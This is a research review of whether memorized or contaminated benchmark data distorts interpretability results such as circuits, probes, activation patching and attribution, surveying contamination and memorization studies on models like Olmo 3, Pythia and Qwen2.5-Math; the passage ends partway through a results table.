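# Does memorization of evaluation data distort interpretability and attribution results?

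## What would it mean for memorized test data to distort an explanation of a model?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its outputs. In most of its methods, a researcher runs the model on example data, records what happens inside it or changes something during the run, and reports an explanation that fits. The dataset is often a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Developers train language models on so much web text that many benchmarks end up in the training data. The presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data is called contamination. Researchers have worried for years about how it affects test scores, but the worry about how it affects explanations is newer, and few studies address it directly.

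If a language model has memorized the answer to a competition math problem, a researcher who traces that answer back through the network and finds a handful of components without which it disappears would be wrong to conclude that those components do the calculation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) built such models in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Scores jumped to the ceiling at around 100 copies. When the problems were reworded, or the wording was kept and the numbers were changed, scores fell to almost exactly zero, the same as for models trained without the test set.

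The components in the researcher's trace would be real, but they would produce a stored solution, and the researcher would be wrong to call that a calculation. Most actual cases are less clear than this one, which involved tiny models trained on many repetitions of the test data. A problem may have appeared only twice in a large model's training data, and the model may also be able to solve it without recalling the answer.

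### Four kinds of explanation

A *circuit* is a small part of a model's network said to carry out a given behavior. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the trace runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A model that had memorized the whole question and its answer could also output "Austin" without any Texas step.

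A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an output. To look for a representation of truth, for instance, a researcher feeds the model a few thousand true and false statements, saves the activations, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also succeeds on statements it was not trained on, researchers usually conclude that the model represents truth. But those statements may have been in the model's own training data.

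*Feature attribution* scores how much each part of an input mattered to an output. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines it narrowly, as splitting one prediction into a contribution from each feature. When a model labels the film review "I love it!" as positive, most of the credit should go to "love".

*Training data attribution* scores how much each training example contributed to an output. As Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain, the most direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes. If $f_D(x)$ is the output on input $x$ after training on dataset $D$, the score of example $j$ is

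$$\psi_j(x) = f_D(x) - f_{D \setminus j}(x).$$

Retraining once per example takes far too much compute for a large model. An *influence function* avoids this retraining by using gradients to estimate how the output would change if one training example had more or less weight. Someone might use this method to look for the documents that taught a model that the Colosseum is in Rome. The top result could be an encyclopedia article or a copy of the test question.

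### Patching and faithfulness

Much of the evidence about circuits comes from *activation patching*, which replaces an internal value with the value from another run to see whether the output depends on it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a simple version.

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one.
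3. See how far the output has moved from "Rome" toward "Paris".
4. Repeat for every other activation of interest.

Researchers can patch in either direction. Copying values from an altered prompt's run into the original run shows which components are necessary for the answer, while copying values from the original run into the altered one shows which are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can disagree when either of two components can produce the answer alone, because breaking only one of them doesn't change the answer. A model that can both recall an answer and work it out might have this structure, and a researcher who broke one route at a time could miss both.

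Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that patching results don't support claims about prompts unlike those in the experiment. If every prompt in a patching study comes from a benchmark in the training data, the study shows only how the model handles questions it was trained on.

Once researchers have a candidate circuit they measure its *faithfulness*, which is how well a circuit or other explanation reproduces the behavior of the full model. They usually start from the logit difference, a measure of how strongly the model favors the right answer over a wrong one. The formula in *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) is, in simplified notation,

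$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}.$$

Here $m_{\text{full}}$ is the logit difference of the untouched model, $m_{\text{circuit}}$ is the difference after the researcher overwrites everything outside the circuit with values from a different prompt, and $m_{\text{none}}$ is the difference after overwriting everything in the model. Suppose the full model favors the right answer by 5.0, the circuit alone by 4.4, and the fully overwritten model by 1.0. Then $F = (4.4 - 1.0)/(5.0 - 1.0) = 0.85$. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models separate living from non-living things, keeps the smallest circuit that reaches this value.

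*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable changes in how faithfulness is measured often shift the score a lot. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing methods of finding circuits, addresses this by measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes instead of at one cutoff. According to *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), faithfulness shows how much performance a circuit can support, not how much the intact model relies on it, since other components may take over when the circuit is removed.

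A more basic limit for this question is that the formula does not depend on where the right answer came from, so a circuit that retrieves a memorized answer can score a perfect 1.

### Exposure, memorization and use

An *exposed item* is a test item that was in the training data, and an *unseen item* is one that was not. *Held-out data* was deliberately kept out of training. These terms describe the dataset, while *memorization* means that the model has stored particular training content and can reproduce an answer or text without working it out. A model does not necessarily memorize an exposed item or use what it has memorized.

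Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, separated the last two in an experiment whose design later studies still follow. They trained BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in masked words, on Wikipedia text mixed with labeled examples from a classification task, such as grading the sentiment of film reviews. The mixture also included a random half of the task's test items, with their labels. They then fine-tuned the model on the task in the ordinary way. Because the split was random, any difference in performance between the halves had to come from including one of them in the mixture.

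Memorization is the gap in how often the model fills in the correct label before fine-tuning, and exploitation is the gap in task accuracy afterwards. With 200 copies of the data, memorization was 60 points and exploitation was almost 40. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorization was 15 points but exploitation was less than 1, so the model had stored labels that barely improved its answers. When the planted items came early in training, exploitation reached 17 points and exceeded measured memorization, so the fill-in test had missed memorized information that the fine-tuned model could use.

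BERT is small and old, and masked-word models memorize much less than the next-word models that replaced them, so the percentages don't apply to current models. But screening a dataset by having the model complete each item can still mislead interpretability researchers. It can remove items whose memorized answers don't affect the model's behavior and keep items whose memorized answers do.

Memorized facts need separate treatment from memorized test items. A model can't work out by reasoning which city the Colosseum stands in, so it has to recall it, and a circuit that retrieves "Rome" is a correct explanation of how the model answers. On a MATH problem, the same kind of circuit would undercut any claim about reasoning. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found in *Hubble* that memorized facts and test items can also behave differently. They trained the Hubble models, which have up to 8 billion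 parameters, on web text with planted passages, biographies and test questions, each appearing between 0 and 256 times. In one variant, they planted only paraphrases. Those models could still supply personal details from the biographies in response to new prompts, but they failed on the original wording of questions they had seen paraphrased from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

### How common exposure is

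Overlap between training and test data is very common, at least in Olmo 3, the model outsiders have examined most closely. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched its published training data, covering all of the data from the later training stages and a 1 percent sample of the rest. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training texts that pose the same task as a test item, or supply the key to it, in different words. These are a type of *near-duplicate*, a training text that repeats a test item with small changes or in other words. Using a language model to judge candidate pairs, they found duplicates for 76 percent of the test problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

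One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its match in the training data does the same thing with different variable names and a different algorithm. Exact-match filters cannot catch such a duplicate, and none of the decontamination methods the team tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicate pairs. But flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a model that learned it from such code has arguably just learned some programming. The 100 percent figure measures exposure and does not show that Olmo 3 memorized MBPP.

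Duplicates of this kind change scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent, and it rose equally on the half left out of training. At a contamination rate they judged realistic, the gain on left-out items was 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related detective benchmark stayed flat, but this is weak evidence that the gains are limited to MuSR, because Olmo 3 started near chance on that benchmark. Wei and colleagues mostly found no gain on unseen items. They planted bare test questions throughout pretraining, whereas the MuSR fine-tuning came at the end and included worked solutions from a stronger model, which probably accounts for much of the difference. If unseen items do benefit, an interpretability study that uses them as a control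 for exposed items from the same benchmark will understate the effect of contamination.

Deleting exact copies of an item from the training data doesn't make it unseen. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first half. After they deleted every exact copy and retrained from scratch, the new model still completed about 40 percent of the passages. Some had near-duplicates in the data or survived there in shorter pieces, and others were predictable, like a counting sequence. With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the retrained model completed about 1 percent. Because some passages are predictable, completing one word for word doesn't prove that the passage was in the training data.

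### Repetition and forgetting

How much a model retains of a test item depends on how often and when the item appears in training, and on how much other data the model is trained on. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, planted benchmark questions in the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. One model, with 774 million parameters, was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the amount the Chinchilla scaling study recommends. It correctly answered 49 percent of held-out questions, 65 percent of questions planted four times, and 96 percent of questions planted 144 times.

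Further training can reduce the advantage a model gains from exposure to test questions. A smaller model trained 144 times on the same questions had no remaining advantage on them after further training on five times the recommended amount of fresh text. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo, an ancestor of Olmo 3, gained 17 points on average from four exposures, then lost 87 percent of that gain during fairly brief further training. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that fresh data dilutes the effect. In Hubble, texts planted only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memory in the final model, while texts planted in the last quarter were memorized better than texts spread throughout. A single copy sometimes raised accuracy on exposed items.

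So a benchmark that leaked into web text early in a long training run may have no effect on the finished model. Contamination in the later stages is more worrying, since little fresh text follows it, and it does happen: Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. (The developers have since fixed this.)

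### Two hypotheses

These experiments all measured answers and probabilities, so any implications for explanations are inferences. Memorization distorts an explanation when a method gives a different result on memorized items than it would on comparable unseen ones, and the researcher presents that result as how the model does the task in general. The explanation can still be accurate for the memorized items.

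One hypothesis is that memorization makes mechanisms look cleaner or more general than they are. The model assigns a memorized answer high probability, so patching effects should be large, and a small circuit might recover nearly all of them. If the researcher also keeps only the questions the model answers correctly, as many studies do, memorized items will be overrepresented. The reported mechanism would then fit items the model saw in training well, but fit unseen items noticeably worse.

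The other hypothesis is that memorization makes mechanisms look narrower. Stored answers may depend on components specific to each item, and a researcher who finds only those could conclude that the model has no general method, even though the model would use one on a new question. Hubble's results on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense pronoun resolution, hint at this. When the question format changed, models did worse on items they had seen in training than on items they had not. If the hypothesis is right, a larger proportion of unseen items than of memorized ones should depend on the same mechanism.

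Both could be true of different models, or of different methods applied to one model, and neither has to be true of a model that has forgotten the items it was exposed to. A difference between exposed and unseen items isn't enough to show that memorization is the cause. New questions may be harder or longer than old ones, or may concern later events. Such *distribution shift*, a difference in kind between the data an explanation was found on and the data it is applied to, can change an explanation even if the model has memorized nothing.

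## Does memorized text leave a distinct trace inside a model?

Contamination matters little to interpretability if a model processes memorized and unseen text in the same way, because a circuit found on exposed items would also be the one the model uses for new items. If it processes them differently, researchers could describe the wrong mechanism, though they might also be able to detect memorized items from the model's internals and drop them. Most teams that have looked for a difference have found one, but memorization may not explain the difference, because memorized text is unusual in other ways. Much of it consists of licenses, famous speeches, templates and code, and a model may well process a software license differently from a news story whether or not it has memorized either.

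### Circuits for reciting a passage

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the circuits that GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, uses to reproduce its training data verbatim. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about 16 million Wikipedia passages from the Pile, its public training dataset, and kept the 4,047 passages whose next 50 tokens it reproduced exactly. Then they shortened each opening until the model stopped reproducing the passage, which gave them a point where a single token separates memorized text from new text.

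Patching needs pairs of prompts, and they built two sets of pairs around that point:

- **Starting to recite.** One prompt is a shortened opening, such as a biography that breaks off after "is a South Korean fencer". The memorized passage continues with a full stop, but the model prefers "who". The other prompt is a similar sentence about a sprinter, which the model has not memorized but does follow with a full stop.
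- **Continuing to recite.** Both prompts have the same opening, and only the last token differs. One ends "is a Polish weightlifter" plus the memorized full stop, and the other ends with the model's own choice, "who".

They used a fast approximation to patching to rank the connections between the model's components, then kept the smallest set with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Starting the memorized text took 141 connections, or 0.43 percent of the model, and continuing it took 14. These sizes depend heavily on the measure. When the team scored the memorized token alone instead of its lead over the predicted token, the set for starting grew to 3,769 connections.

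The starting circuit also controlled continuation. Overwriting it cut the rate at which the model produced the memorized token from 97 percent to about 13 percent, nearly the same as overwriting everything. The 14-connection continuing circuit did much worse on the starting task, with a faithfulness of 0.41. Lasy and colleagues conclude that circuits that can start a recitation can also continue it, but circuits that only continue one can't start it. Part of this difference comes from size, since a continuing circuit with 141 connections reached 0.73.

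Blocking recitation worked on other kinds of text too. Overwriting the 14 connections cut how often the model produced the memorized token from 78 to 10 percent on GitHub code, from 86 to 20 percent on the Enron emails, and from 90 to 4 percent on web pages. Restoring recitation was harder. On web pages, the same circuit raised the rate only from 5 to 24 percent. Both circuits failed when the team overwrote activations with zeros or averages instead of values from the paired prompt.

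It isn't clear that these circuits are specific to memorization. In the continuing pairs, only the last token differs, so any circuit that carries the identity of that token forward would pass the test. In the starting pairs, the values that promote the full stop come from a sentence the model has not memorized, so the 141 connections may just carry the choice between a full stop and "who" in sports biographies. Lasy and colleagues also suggest that blocking may work by promoting other tokens rather than by targeting memorization. Random circuits scored close to zero, which rules out chance, but a better comparison would be a circuit for ordinary next-word choice in sentences the model has not memorized.

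### Guessing and recalling

A model can guess that "He" follows "is a Polish weightlifter." without ever having seen the sentence. In *Guess or Recall?* (2026), Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier separated such guesses from recall. They used three Pythia models (2.8 to 12 billion parameters) and 64-token passages from the Pile. A passage counted as memorized if the model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They then trained small image-recognition networks to sort passages using only the model's attention weights, which measure how much each token draws on each earlier one.

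They first tried an existing scheme that divides memorized passages into three groups: those with more than five copies in the training data, those that follow a template, and the rest. The last group is supposed to be few-shot memorization, meaning text the model stored after only a few appearances. The networks often put these passages in the wrong group, and the scheme's worst F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) was 64.7 percent. Of the 54 schemes they compared, the best had three classes and a worst score of 89.0 percent:

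- *guess*, where most of the continuation follows from the opening, as in lines of drawing code numbered 22, 23, 24;
- *recall*, which covers all other memorized passages;
- *non-memorized*.

Neither few-shot memorization nor heavy duplication had its own attention pattern. This matters for benchmarks because a leaked test question may well have only a few copies in the training data. If the model can reproduce it anyway, the text may be predictable or have uncounted near-duplicates, two explanations that Liu and colleagues found.

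The study did find differences in how models process recalled and non-memorized text, though. The networks confused the two only about 4 percent of the time. Guessing also depended on low layers, where attention linked repeated patterns, while recall depended on the last few layers, where each token drew on the handful just before it. Earlier researchers had tied memorization to an attention head in the low layers, but Dentan and colleagues found that 54 percent of the samples in that work were code, so the head may have more to do with guessing.

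An intervention study also points to the later layers. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, disabled attention in one layer at a time by making each token attend only to itself. In the later layers, this sharply reduced verbatim recall but largely preserved scores on general benchmarks. In the early layers, it damaged both. But verbatim recall is easier to disrupt than benchmark performance, because it required 32 or 50 correct tokens in a row, while most of the benchmarks ask for one choice among a few. If an intervention left the model with a 98 percent chance of getting each token right, only about 36 percent of 50-token recitations would be fully correct ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$), while a multiple-choice score might barely move.

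Text type is the main confound in the attention study. In the examples Dentan and colleagues print, the guessed passages are drawing code and a build file, the recalled one is a news commentary with 783 copies, and the non-memorized one is academic prose. A network could learn to tell these apart without detecting memorization, and the team chose the classification scheme because its classes were easy to separate. Like Lasy and colleagues' work, the study does hold exposure constant, since it compares memorized text with training text the model didn't memorize. Neither study includes unseen text.

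### A probe with 99.9 percent accuracy

*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) reports a probe that separates memorized from other text in Pythia 1B with 99.9 percent accuracy. Slonski started with 100 memorized texts, including speeches, Bible passages and licenses, and paired each with a similar text the model had not memorized. Single neurons could separate the two groups with up to 99 percent accuracy. Slonski then used one neuron to label two million tokens of general text as memorized or not, and trained the probe on those labels.

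The 99.9 percent therefore measures how well the probe agrees with one neuron. The memorized tokens also came mostly from books, speeches, licenses and disclaimers, while the others could come from anywhere. Slonski pointed this out and retested the probe on samples from matched sources, where accuracy stayed near 100 percent. This is much better evidence, but the second test isn't independent of the first if the matched samples overlap with those used to identify the neuron.

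Slonski's robustness checks suggest that the probe partly tracks context. On a 100-point scale, unmemorized speeches scored 0.2 at layer 9 but 52 when they followed five memorized speeches, although the model's predictions hardly changed. The effect usually wore off after about 20 tokens. Just announcing a passage from the Bible raised scores in the early layers. The probe also flagged stock phrases such as "Click here to", which Slonski did not consider memorized.

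### The separability null

A probe can tell almost any two sets of text apart, because they will differ in something. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) measured how much of a memorization probe's success comes from differences unrelated to memorization.

1. Collect several memorized passages and write two altered versions of each in the same style. The MIT software license begins "Permission is hereby granted". One altered version begins "Permission is explicitly denied", and the other "Authorization is hereby withheld".
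2. At each layer, train a probe to separate the memorized passages from the first set of altered versions, leaving one passage out. Test it on the one left out, and repeat for every passage.
3. Do the same with the two sets of altered versions. The model has memorized neither, so whatever the probe picks up here is something other than memorization.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

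At layer $d$, the memorization-specific gap is

$$g_d = A_{\text{memorized vs. altered}}(d) - A_{\text{altered vs. altered}}(d).$$

The second term is the separability null. Chance is 0.5, but in the middle layers the null reached roughly 0.7 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 on Mistral-7B. A probe with 80 percent accuracy on Mistral might therefore have detected no memorization. Shuffling the labels, a more common control, gave about 0.5 and would not have revealed the problem.

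A gap remained after the correction, averaging 0.191 across layers on GPT-2 Medium and 0.297 on Mistral-7B, but the sets contained only seven passages for GPT-2 Medium and five for Mistral-7B. A more serious concern is that a randomly initialized Pythia-70M, which can't have memorized anything, still had an average gap of 0.188, against 0.323 for the trained model. More than half of the trained model's average gap therefore seems to come from the texts and the architecture. The evidence from the last layer is more convincing, because the untrained model's gap there was about zero and the trained model's was 0.241.

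The null may also be too lenient. Both altered licenses are odd, invented refusals, while the original is a normal document, so a probe could learn to separate normal text from odd text, and the null would not rule this out. One result counts against this explanation: when Rupa and Andy ran the GPT-2 Medium probe on 19 legal passages that the model had not memorized, the probe labeled only 15 percent of them memorized. In a Pythia-70M test, they gave memorized and control texts the same opening and matched their vocabulary, and accuracy fell to between 59 and 73 percent. A larger set of 30 documents taken directly from the Pile gave a peak gap of 0.413, but 28 of the 30 came from GitHub.

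In Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy took one layer's activations and removed the direction that the probe uses. The gap at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the passages almost as well as before. A researcher could therefore use this direction to flag memorized text but would be wrong to say that it produces the recitation.

### One direction for reasoning and recall

All of this concerns passages that a model recites. A benchmark question needs an answer, and Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, argue that one direction in a model's activations governs whether it reasons or recalls. They computed the direction at each layer as a difference between two averages:

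$$r = \text{mean activation on reasoning questions} - \text{mean activation on memory questions}.$$

They studied four model families with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding a multiple of $r$ during a run raised Gemma2-9B's accuracy on the reasoning questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 29 to 45 percent. Subtracting it raised accuracy on the memory questions from 38 to 50 percent. Most other gains were smaller, several of them only a point or two.

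However, the two groups differ in what the questions ask, not in whether the model has memorized them. GPT-4o scored each MMLU-Pro question on how much reasoning it needs, and the team classed math word problems as reasoning and factual trivia as memory. A memorized word problem would still count as a reasoning question. The direction held up across languages and question formats, so it probably doesn't depend on wording. But because it separates kinds of question, it applies to memorized test items only by analogy.

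Hong and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 of those problems and generates 50 versions of each by changing the numbers and other details. When they subtracted the reasoning direction, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and subtracting a small amount of it slightly improved accuracy on GSM8K. They suggest that the models had been exposed to GSM8K and were partly recalling its answers. That is plausible, but the new versions may also be harder, and the experiment didn't include a comparison model known to be unexposed to GSM8K.

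### Early commitment on leaked problems

In *LogitTrace* (first titled *MemLens*), He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to detect contaminated math problems from how an answer forms across a model's layers. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the activations of each earlier layer to get a provisional prediction at that depth. For the first token of the answer, they recorded the probability of each digit from 0 to 9 and how concentrated those probabilities were. A small network then used this record to classify the problem as contaminated or clean. The models tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers on contaminated problems, while their preference built up gradually on clean ones.

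On Qwen-2.5-7B, the detector caught 95.6 percent of contaminated problems and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of clean ones. With reworded problems, it still caught 63 percent, while a test of whether the model could complete the problem text caught 17 percent.

The contaminated problems were ones the model could complete word for word, drawn from MATH-500 and the 1983 to 2024 editions of AIME, a US high-school competition. The clean problems came from AIME 2025, LiveMathBench and Minerva Math. These sets differ in difficulty and answer format, and either difference could change how early a digit emerges. The clean group may also include problems the models saw in training. He and colleagues describe all three clean sources as newer than the models, but Minerva Math dates from 2022, about two years before the oldest model they tested.

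They also fine-tuned a model on a set of target problems and applied the same detector to those problems before and after. The share flagged rose from 2.2 percent to as much as 45.1 percent, depending on how many parameters the fine-tuning could change. Because the problems were the same both times, their difficulty and format can't explain the rise. But the team did not report scores for similar problems left out of the fine-tuning, so the model may have learned to commit early on this type of problem in general. The detector also missed many memorized problems, flagging fewer than half when the most heavily fine-tuned model could complete 78.5 percent exactly.

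The detector labeled 94.9 percent of the math questions in MMLU as seen, and Qwen-2.5-Math-7B was much more accurate on those than on the rest. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector works on new benchmarks. But easy questions would produce the same pattern if a model settles on their answers early and gets them right, so the result may not show that the model had seen the questions before.

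### Comparing text from the same source

The best way to rule out such differences is to compare exposed and unseen text from one source, or to vary exposure while keeping the text the same. With these controls, the trace is much fainter. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) counted exact copies of 747 sentences from six classic novels in the public training data of two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia. Comparing how well a model from each family predicts the same sentence largely cancels out how easy the sentence is to predict. At 7 billion parameters, the model with more copies of a sentence in its training data tended to predict it slightly better. The rank correlation between copies and prediction error was −0.08, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. At 13 billion parameters, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

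Nik Khah tried to separate exposed sentences from versions with a word or two changed, using only the model's prediction error. The score is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random exposed item above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing. Ordinary sentences scored 0.60, and twelve famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, scored 0.83. But lines with that many copies are famous everywhere, so the test could not separate the effect of exposure from that of fame. The score also depended on the choice of controls, rising from 0.83 to 0.94 for the same famous lines when Nik Khah replaced the edited versions with newly composed prose.

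These results concern prediction error, and activations may hold more evidence of memorization. The results also don't rule out harm from a few copies of a test question. Four copies were enough to raise accuracy in Bordt and colleagues' experiment, although their models trained on far less text in total, so each copy had more effect.

In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on model activations to separate text a model had seen from text it had not, and compared them with a baseline that used only the wording. On Wikipedia text split by date, a probe on Qwen2-7B reached an AUROC of 0.78, well above the baseline. However, splitting by date introduces distribution shift. On two datasets used to train Tulu 3, where the seen and held-out text came from the same source, the best scores were only 0.55 and 0.61.

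They then ran a cleaner test, using the kind of random split that Magar and Schwartz used. They fine-tuned Tulu2-7B on a random selection of competition math problems and held out the rest. At each layer they took two measurements. One was how well a probe could recover the next token of the correct solution from the activations, and the other was how well the model's own output layer could. For either measurement $X$, the effect of exposure is

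$$\text{effect} = (X_{\text{after}} - X_{\text{before}})_{\text{exposed}} - (X_{\text{after}} - X_{\text{before}})_{\text{held-out}}.$$

Subtracting the change on held-out problems removes the effect of whatever the model learned about such problems in general. The LogitTrace experiment lacked this control. Both measurements rose more for exposed problems, and the difference grew with the number of passes through the data. Activation patching located the effect in the middle layers. This is strong evidence that exposure leaves an internal trace even when nothing else differs. However, the evidence comes from repeated fine-tuning at the end of training, and a solution can become easier to read from the activations without coming from a different circuit.

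The trace also depends on the type of training. Dai and colleagues tested two auditing methods that use reinforcement learning to draw out text a model was trained on. The methods changed how strongly the output layer expressed the solutions to exposed problems, but had little effect on what a probe could recover. In another experiment, they exposed a model to test problems through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers without using the written solutions. The model's behavior on those problems changed, but detectors that look for unusually predictable text did no better than before. The ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data leaked at the reinforcement learning stage, so a researcher who screened them for predictable text could easily have missed the leak.

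## What happens inside a model that was trained on the benchmark?

A circuit found on a leaked benchmark is most misleading when its components don't matter on fresh problems. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) report such a case in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open math model. When they undid the latest round of training in three of its layers, accuracy fell by 12 points on problems they classed as leaked but did not fall on comparable problems from a newer benchmark. This is the most direct evidence so far that a mechanism found on leaked problems can be missing on others, but several details of the study weaken it.

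### Gains from random rewards

The study starts from an odd result in reinforcement learning. Normally, the model writes several solutions to a math problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. Earlier researchers had instead rewarded solutions at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, random rewards still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

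Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so a model that improves when trained on them must already have had most of what it needed. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized the answers. When they gave it the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it wrote out the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and answered 53.6 percent of the truncated problems correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed only 3.8 percent. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than Qwen, Qwen completed none. When they trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, it improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random ones.

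Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much worse when a prompt uses the official chat format, which it had not seen in its original training. Much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only returned the model to the accuracy it already had without that format. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of recall, but a model could recover a real ability in the same way.

### Which problems count as leaked

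Yan and colleagues compared the original model with a version trained with spurious rewards. They called a problem leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards, and stable if the model got it right both times. They used MATH-500 and MinervaMath, a set of science and math problems, as the contaminated benchmarks, and LiveMathBench as the fresh one.

This rule classifies problems by a change in accuracy, without checking whether the model had seen them. It also seems to have labeled as leaked many problems the original model could already solve, because that model scored 78 percent on the leaked group from MATH-500 in a later test. The original model may have narrowly missed these problems earlier, or failed them because of the chat format. The trained model scored 98 percent, so a newly activated shortcut can explain at most 20 percentage points of its score on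 this group.

The stable group isn't made up only of problems solved by reasoning either. If Qwen can complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500, it can complete 273 problems, but only 128 went from wrong to right. So at least 145 problems that the model can recite must be outside the leaked group, and many of them are probably in the stable one. A contrast between the two groups might understate the effect of memorization, or it might reflect something else, such as difficulty.

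MinervaMath may not have leaked. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete only one of its 272 problems (0.37 percent), and He and colleagues used it as a clean benchmark for their detector. Completion tests miss some memorized answers. But if MinervaMath is clean and removing the supposed shortcut lowers accuracy on it, that is evidence that the shortcut also helps with unseen problems.

### Perplexity and patching

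Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ of an answer, after reading the question and the earlier tokens, then the perplexity of an answer with $T$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}.$$

Perplexity is lower when a model gives the correct tokens higher probability, and it would be 2 if every correct token had a probability of one half. Yan and colleagues tracked perplexity over 150 steps of training that rewarded incorrect answers, which also raises Qwen's scores. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity on the answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. Both rose in Llama and OLMo 2. On LiveMathBench, answer perplexity stayed high.

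They conclude that training created a direct path from question to stored answer and made the model somewhat worse at processing ordinary text. The pattern fits that conclusion, but a model that had become better at solving MATH-500 problems would also assign higher probability to their answers, while still assigning low probability to the answers to harder problems. In a second test, which is more specific to memorization, the model completed more of the leaked group's problems from partial prompts after training than before, with no such improvement on LiveMathBench.

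To find where this happens, the team copied activations from the trained model into the original one, a layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this reproduced. Most of the effect came from the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens separately and that many researchers see as the main store of facts. Copying MLP activations worked well from the early layers up to layer 20, but reproduced much less of the gain at layer 21. Yan and colleagues call layers 18 to 20 the functional anchor, which triggers retrieval, and the layers from 21 on structural adapters, which adjust to the retrieved signal.

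Patching earlier layers also restored much of the gain, so the choice of layers 18 to 20 rests partly on two other measurements. Leaked and stable problems diverge most at layers 18 to 20, and a probe separates them best at layer 20. Both measurements could reflect problem difficulty, because the original model had already solved the stable problems. The Llama comparison is also limited evidence, because training had barely improved Llama, so patching had almost nothing to restore. Qwen3-8B, a newer model that can also complete the leaked problems, did not show the patching pattern, so exposure isn't enough to produce it.

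In a more suggestive example, a MATH-500 problem gives the inequality $-4 < 2(x-1) < 8$, whose solution has the form $a < x < b$, and asks for $a + b$. The answer is 4. In one run, the model failed to add 1 to the upper bound and answered 3, but the logit lens showed that the MLP blocks in layers 23 to 25 were still promoting "4". The model may have memorized that answer, or it may have calculated it correctly in parallel with the faulty written working, which is plausible because the sum is only $-1 + 5$.

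### Resetting the layers

In the most important test, Yan and colleagues restored the original MLP weights in chosen layers of the trained model. They also tried the reverse, keeping the trained weights in a few layers and resetting the rest. The table gives percent accuracy on problems that went from wrong to right.

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98 | 88 | 70 |
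| Layers 18–20 reset | 86 | 72 | 70 |
| Layers 21–22 reset | 92 | 78 | 70 |
| Only layers 21–22 kept | 80 | 32 | 70 |
| Original model | 78 | 50 | not given |

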